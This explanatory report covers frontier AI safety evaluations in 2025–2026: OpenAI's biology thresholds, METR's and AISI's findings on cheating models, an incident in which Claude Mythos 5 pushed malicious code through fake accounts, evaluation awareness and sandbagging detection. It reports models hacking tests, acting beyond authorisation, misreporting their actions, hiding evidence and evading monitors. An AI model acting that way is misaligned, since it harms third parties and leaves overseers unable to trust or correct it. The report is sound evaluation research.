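OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but had not reached its High threshold.

The scores don't settle whether o3 reached OpenAI's High threshold. The model fell short of both expert consensus baselines, but it beat most individual experts on the tacit-knowledge test, and a model doesn't need to equal an expert to help a novice. OpenAI didn't explain what scores would have put o3 at High, or how it weighed a good result on one test against a poor one on another.

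OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that the model could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. The model had solved 59% of them when given 12 attempts at each, and the card contains no figure for what would have been sufficient.

Without a threshold, a model's classification depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI kept o3 below High in biology while describing it as close to the line. Three months later, in July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer, and despite similar doubt treated it as High as a precaution. The *ChatGPT agent* system card acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

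### The same tests in 2026

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, includes much of the missing reasoning. OpenAI hypothesized that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially unwritten know-how and working out why an experiment failed. It set a threshold for each of four tests of that skill, three of them developed from the o3 tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same thresholds.

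| Test | Threshold | Basis for the threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score | GPT-6 Astra (if refusals count as correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 43.5% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct | 63.3% (90.0%) |
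| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.0% | 48.4% (63.5%) |

GPT-5.6 passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High. This was cautious, because OpenAI thought two of those three tests might be saturated. Readers can follow this reasoning and disagree with a particular step, which they could not do with the o3 card.

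OpenAI doesn't explain whether two passes out of four would have been enough. It also doesn't justify using a good expert's score as the threshold for when a model becomes useful to a novice. A model that does worse than most experts might still help a novice a lot.

The expert groups are also small. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score. The tacit-knowledge test has a stricter standard than the others. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile there too, the threshold would have been 63%, the figure in its 2025 card, and o3 had already passed that.

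How a company scores refusals can determine whether a model passes. GPT-6 Astra answered 63.3% of the tacit-knowledge questions correctly, well below the threshold, but it refused many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound on the model's knowledge, which raises the score to 90.0%. Excluding the refused questions would give about 86%. OpenAI chose the most cautious of these figures and published the raw score beside it.

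OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.6 was not Critical in biology is harder to assess because it depends on low scores. The company named designing new pathogens as an important obstacle and chose three proxy tasks for it. GPT-5.6 scored below the threshold on all three, but by September OpenAI was retiring two of those tasks.

In one of the retired tests, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. GPT-5.6 scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%, against a threshold of 30%. If credit requires naming the one binding protein and no others, choosing a single protein at random would score 20%. Scores below that suggest the models were often wrong about how many proteins to choose, so the test may have been a poor measure of their knowledge of biology.

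OpenAI dropped the test partly because of a different flaw. A setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name, and some intermediate versions of the model had inferred from this that there was only one right answer.

OpenAI introduced three replacement tests based on unpublished laboratory results, and GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all three. For each test, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult" and that its figure was preliminary, informed by internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI described the evidence honestly, but the Critical decision still depends heavily on expert judgement.

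OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups the biology tests by the level they help to assess and puts others under "additional informational assessments". This grouping makes it easier to see which tests OpenAI used for its decision. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one exploratory test, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

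For the High level in biology, OpenAI has closed most of the gap that critics found in 2025. It has published its thresholds for the Critical level but can't yet give strong reasons for them.

### Whether companies kept their promises to test and publish

Many companies published much less than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025 and found that three had reported no dangerous-capability tests. Meta, one of the other four, said it had run biological and cybersecurity tests on Llama 4 but had not published the results.

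In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments made to the White House. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

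These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also get zero. The scores don't establish that 11 companies broke the promise, only that the public had no way of knowing whether they had kept it.

The best-known late report is the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

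Google's explanation depends on what counts as a release. If people can already use a model, calling it experimental does not reduce the risk to them, so the report should have come first. The biology results Google later published were scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison and no indication of what result would have changed Google's conclusion.

### Reasons for withholding details

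Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards for GPT-5.6 summarizes an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. OpenAI also wrote four scenarios for new biological threats and withheld them because the descriptions could themselves be dangerous. It showed them to selected outside experts, whose work led to six new tasks for testing the safeguards.

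Keeping test questions secret also helps to prevent contamination, and OpenAI has never published those in its tacit-knowledge test.

These reasons apply to threat scenarios, test questions and the weak points of filters, but not to thresholds, the number of attempts or the rule for combining several tests. Knowing that OpenAI's threshold for ProtocolQA is 54% doesn't help a would-be attacker, and OpenAI has published the figure without apparent harm.

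Outside testers can examine some of what the public can't see. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused all along, so the weakness was in one layer of protection while another still worked.

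### The model OpenAI did not release

Events in 2026 have weakened the case of critics who doubted in 2025 that test results would ever much affect what companies did. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its newest models. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

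OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

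Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a model the company shelved had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and the other testing how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

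So voluntary tests can stop a release, even one the company has already scheduled. These tests checked alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A bad alignment result is easier to act on than a low capability score is to interpret, because testers who see a model deceive people have found a problem, even if they missed others.

The decision was also easier than some future ones may be. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra weeks before, so it still had a strong new model to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI had set the standard itself and could have lowered it if a rival had been further ahead.

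## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that cheated

A model can distort its own test results without its developer's help. In June 2026 METR, the evaluation organisation behind the RE-Bench tasks, ran a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Sol broke the rules so often that METR got three very different estimates of its ability from the same test and considered none of them reliable.

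### How METR measures a time horizon

METR sums up a model's ability in one number, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists on a set of tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then had each model attempt each task about eight times, and fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures:

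P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A program fits h and β to the results. Arena fits the same kind of curve to its battles, with an opponent in place of a task.

The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and Kwa and colleagues found that it was a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours might therefore manage only two-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

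METR tested Sol on 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, but METR has human times for only five of those, and the other lengths are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the long end of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

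A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to solve about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

It also doesn't mean that a model can do two hours of an employee's work. Unlike most work, the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people METR timed were also new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it.

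One tenfold increase in the time horizon can be harder to achieve than another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

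### How two results can move the estimate

Suppose a model attempts eight tasks once each. They take a person 15 minutes, 30 minutes, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. The model solves everything up to an hour, fails the 2-hour task, solves the 4-hour task and fails the three longest. The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at about 2.8 hours.

Now suppose the model got the right answers on the 8-hour and 32-hour tasks by cheating, and the testers marked them as failures for that reason. If the testers count these two results as successes instead, the 50% point rises to about 61 hours, almost twice the length of the longest task. The model then has successes at nearly every length, so the best-fitting curve slopes down very gently and reaches 50% only far beyond the data.

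The testers could also drop the two results. That gives an estimate of about 3.4 hours, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the one long task left, a 16-hour task that the model failed. If the model had solved that task, the fit would give roughly 100,000 hours.

METR's real data has more tasks and more attempts, but it has the same weakness. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was now strictly better, because the curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because this removed a few research tasks on which the model had done very well.

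Failures on longer tasks can lower a model's time horizon. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but had a horizon of only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours.

### Three estimates for one model

In some attempts, Sol exploited weaknesses in the test software to access hidden tests or answers. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

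| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Toy example | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 2.8 hours | About 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Count as successes | 61 hours | Over 270 hours |
| Drop | 3.4 hours | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |

The top of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared METR to someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, and would reasonably start to doubt the scale.

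Counting cheating as failure probably makes Sol look weaker than it is, because a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to solve the task honestly, and the test doesn't measure whether it could. As Transformer noted, the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was several months older, and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model.

Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, and the result is far outside the range METR considers reliable. Dropping the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It may also make the estimated time horizon too long, because Sol may have cheated mainly when it was stuck, and dropping those attempts would remove many failures.

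All three estimates also assume that METR found all the cheating. Any cheating it missed on a long task counts as an honest success in every row of the table. For a standard evaluation, METR runs a model six times on each task, uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and then has several people review the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

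Sol was an extreme case of a common problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating by other models in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the non-profit research institute MIRI, cites a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode. In that test, a model has to recreate a program without seeing its code.

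OpenAI suggested that Sol's cheating may be a side effect of training it to follow instructions better and be more persistent. A model that keeps looking for a way to finish the task will sometimes find one that the testers ruled out. OpenAI saw something similar when it simulated its own employees' coding work. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though it did so in only about one case in 400, by Transformer's reading of the chart. During real internal use at OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted the contents of three others without asking.

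### How METR still reached a conclusion

METR had to judge whether Sol was dangerous even though it had no usable time horizon for the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise either by the model outperforming human research scientists or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches Critical, it will halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

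METR judged that Sol was not Critical. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research.

OpenAI went further and put Sol below High. The system card partly explains why. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol did clearly better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. It was also much better at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI noted that this is a long way from designing and carrying out a training run for a frontier model.

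METR's conclusion is probably right, because fully automating AI research would take much more capability than these results show. But METR didn't produce most of the evidence itself, and the trend is weak evidence about any single model, since the main reason to test a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

The time horizon couldn't have settled the matter either. Kwa and colleagues had written that a model with a horizon of one month (167 working hours) might be transformative and might even be able to cause a catastrophe. One of the three estimates for Sol is above that level, and another's interval runs from far below it to far above it.

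This is also a problem for rules based on time horizons. The blog post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed it. It proposes that OpenAI stop when an independent body finds a 50% horizon of more than two months (about 334 hours). Under that rule, the decision on Sol could have depended on how the independent body treated the cheating.

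### Cheating in the AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in its own tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, examines cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The model has to hack to succeed, but only within a defined scope. AISI counted any action outside that scope, or against the stated rules, as cheating. It did not prompt any model to cheat.

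AISI used a language model to read the full record of each test and label any cheating, and checked the model's accuracy against examples that people had found by hand. The model may still have missed some cheating, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI thinks this is because cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability. That seems plausible, but AISI compared finished models, so it couldn't tell which parts of the training were responsible.

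Sol had METR's highest cheating rate, but according to OpenAI it tried to cheat in slightly fewer of AISI's samples than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (12% compared with 15%). The two organisations used different tasks and instructions, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A company could therefore quote a low cheating rate from one test even if its model cheats a lot in another.

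Even a rare attempt can be serious. AISI had set up one task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. Sol ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, and AISI has since tightened its security. In the Hugging Face break-in that July, OpenAI's models did get into another organisation's systems during a test.

When AISI's researchers asked models whether they had cheated, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often a model described the action accurately but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may be genuine misunderstandings rather than lies.

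Reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while it works, also missed some cheating. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI guards against cheating mainly by having people read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. As far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This is reasonable evidence against crude cheating, but reviewers could miss a shortcut that looks like an honest solution, and it would then stay in the score. Nobody can directly count the cases that every reviewer missed. AISI expects review to become less reliable as models improve, and worries that pressure to work quickly may leave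 testers too little time to do it properly.

In the toy example, two of the eight results multiplied the horizon by more than 20. Reviewers who catch most cheating may therefore still publish a badly wrong estimate if the cheating they miss is on the longest tasks.

### The terms of METR's access

OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI provided a guide to its harness and answers to a risk questionnaire. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI have given it free access to their models.

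In return, METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report. METR says the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. It could also freely publish anything based only on information that is now public.

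The written terms gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did. METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. This could well have covered part of METR's judgement on the Critical threshold, since METR relied on scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore warned readers not to rely on the evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability".

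METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, carried the same notice about review and approval. But METR had got better terms for another project by the time it tested Sol. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used their AI agents internally, and none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report.

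Any of the companies could still have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had affected some of its decisions, such as how hard to push back on removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

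METR still called the Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward". It thinks that developers should be able to show outsiders technical details without those details spreading, and that they can reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. Working informally also lets both sides try out what an outside evaluation should contain before anyone has to negotiate formal oversight.

OpenAI approved a report saying that its new flagship model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested this way, so the right of approval didn't prevent embarrassing findings from being published. But the public sees only the reports that companies approve, and one critical report is weak evidence about whether a company would approve a finding that threatened a release.

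### Whether the misconduct is reassuring

OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company involving Sol, including attempts by the model to conceal what it had done. METR found these reports somewhat reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI is catching and reporting this kind of misconduct, the company would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power or pretended to share its developers' aims.

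METR credited OpenAI for extensively monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing the incidents with METR, and not training the model against its chain of thought. Such training penalises a model for what it writes there, which could teach it to keep its bad intentions out of its written reasoning while still acting on them.

The argument has some force, because a company that had no working monitoring, or that hid the results, would have had little to report. But the incidents show only that OpenAI catches some misconduct, probably the most obvious cases. They don't show what share it misses. AISI's finding that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning suggests the share could be substantial.

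A METR researcher had also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and had disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, which are roughly equivalent to a model's chain of thought. So the reassurance METR takes from OpenAI's monitoring depends a lot on models continuing to write down their plans.

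Transformer raised a further doubt, citing Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned much less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This could mean that Sol detected tests less often or that it detected them without mentioning it.

METR acknowledged the limits of its argument, writing that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents with Sol already suggested this, including its attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot show whether a model has improved or has become better at hiding its misbehavior, and that finding out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

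## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) encountered the problem METR described when it investigated a security incident of its own. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by asking them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI ran this challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

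AISI had deliberately left internet access on. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off, so the test conditions differed from those ordinary customers get. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer spotted the malicious code, and that Mythos 5 kept trying until it reached its limit on text and the run ended. The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*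 (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack resulted from a factual mistake, and better information should have stopped it.

### Replaying the attack

On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then let the model continue. Another model, without internet access, simulated the responses of websites and programs, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

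The researchers first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they stopped at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer.

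With about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so it gave Mythos 5 both a plan and reasons to drop it. A clear limit in the system prompt, where operators normally put such limits, might have worked better. Even so, a lack of information can't explain what Mythos 5 did.

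Three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also sometimes cited the computer's clock, which correctly gave the year as 2026.

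Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such errors, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 made more of them as an attack went on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. A model's statement that its situation is simulated is therefore weak evidence that it had grounds to think so, and testers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour because of it.

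### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would start such an attack themselves. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
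|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
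| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it expected the attack to be difficult. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. They were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs.

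Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs. It attacks at rate *x* in those runs and at rate *y* in the rest. The tester sees only the average:

observed attack rate = a·x + (1 − a)·y.

Two models can each attack in 6% of test runs but behave differently in real work. Say the first never recognises the test, while the second recognises it in 90% of runs, never attacks in those, and attacks in 60% of the others. In real work, where there is no test to recognise, the first would still attack 6% of the time and the second about 60%.

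The formula also shows how often the newer models would have to recognise the test for awareness to explain their results. Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 and held back only when it recognised the test. If recognition happened at random, it would have to happen in more than 99% of runs to bring the attack rate down to 0.3%. If it happened mainly when the model was considering an attack, about 60% of runs would be enough.

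That is a high level of test awareness. I would conclude from the figures that training partly explains the result, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. This is compatible with Anthropic's suggestion, reported by XenoSpectrum, that improved training may have contributed.

Anthropic's own simulations also showed an improvement, but the results were less favourable than AISI's. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. A reader who saw only AISI's 0.3% figure would think the problem had almost gone away.

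A test can also overstate how often a model would attack in reality, because a model that thinks the websites and people around it are fake may attack, expecting no harm. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the victims existed.

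### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to count the statements about being tested in its reasoning. This misses any recognition the model doesn't write down, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says the model's awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always verbalized".

The number of comments a model makes about being tested can also change for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30% more of these comments than Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, this was mostly because the model refused more often and phrased its refusals differently.

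Testers can instead ask the model what it thinks the task is for. When AISI asked Mythos 5 this after the simulated challenges, the model identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the possibility unprompted in 2% of runs. Because the question itself invites suspicion, the answers don't show that the model had already recognised the test while deciding whether to attack.

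UK AISI had seen a similar gap before, in the tests described in *Investigating models for misalignment*. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when unprompted, but both could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

Anthropic also looks for awareness in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For its recent models, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have affected something the model chose to do. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the shares of transcripts that reached this score:

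- Claude Opus 5: 32%
- Claude Mythos 5.1: 35%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 36%
- Claude Mythos 5.2: 43%

The model may have recognised the test in many more than 43% of transcripts, because a transcript in which it recognised the test but did nothing about it scores below 6. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. That figure comes from a different assessment with a different definition, so the two are not directly comparable.

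Reading a model's internal activity also depends on the investigator and the judge interpreting it correctly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Real traffic provides a baseline for all these measures. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though the work was real. If the rate in a test is far higher, something about the test probably reveals that it is a test. If the rates match, the test may be realistic, or the model may recognise it without saying so.

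Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity on evaluations and in real usage, and reported in the system card that the model's representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". That alone doesn't establish that the model acts on the difference. Test prompts and real prompts differ in length, style and subject, and a model's internal activity will reflect those differences too.

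### Does recognition change behaviour?

The most direct way to find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to change only its awareness of being tested. Researchers can look for the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and run the same test again. If the model then behaves worse, the original result overstated how well it behaves. Researchers also need to suppress some unrelated activity for comparison, because any interference might make a model behave worse.

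Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes an experiment that inhibited these representations, so the method is available. cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes that model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a reader who learns that awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts needs to know whether the model became more careful, and by how much.

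Anthropic says in the Sonnet 5 card that awareness of being tested "has so far shown only modest behavioral effects". In its published principles for Claude, it also asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. If a model did this perfectly, recognising a test would not distort the result.

AISI's replays give this reply some support. The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer but not how often it attacked, so a model's stated view of its situation can have little to do with its actions. But the clarifications concerned whether the victim was real, not whether someone was checking the model's alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that suspecting such a check generally led models not to attack. From reading transcripts, they think this suspicion may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record in the replays.

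### Sandbagging

Awareness of being tested could also distort tests of ability. A model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly, which would lower its score, whereas cheating of the kind METR found in Sol raises it. To sandbag only on a dangerous-capability test, a model would have to recognise that test.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models using their answers, their internal activity or further training, but could not do so reliably.

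Further training was the most successful way to recover the hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models performed at their full level. But some honest models improved as well, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

False positives matter a lot if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags, and a detection method flags it but also flags 10 of the 99 that don't. Only one of the 11 flagged models is then sandbagging.

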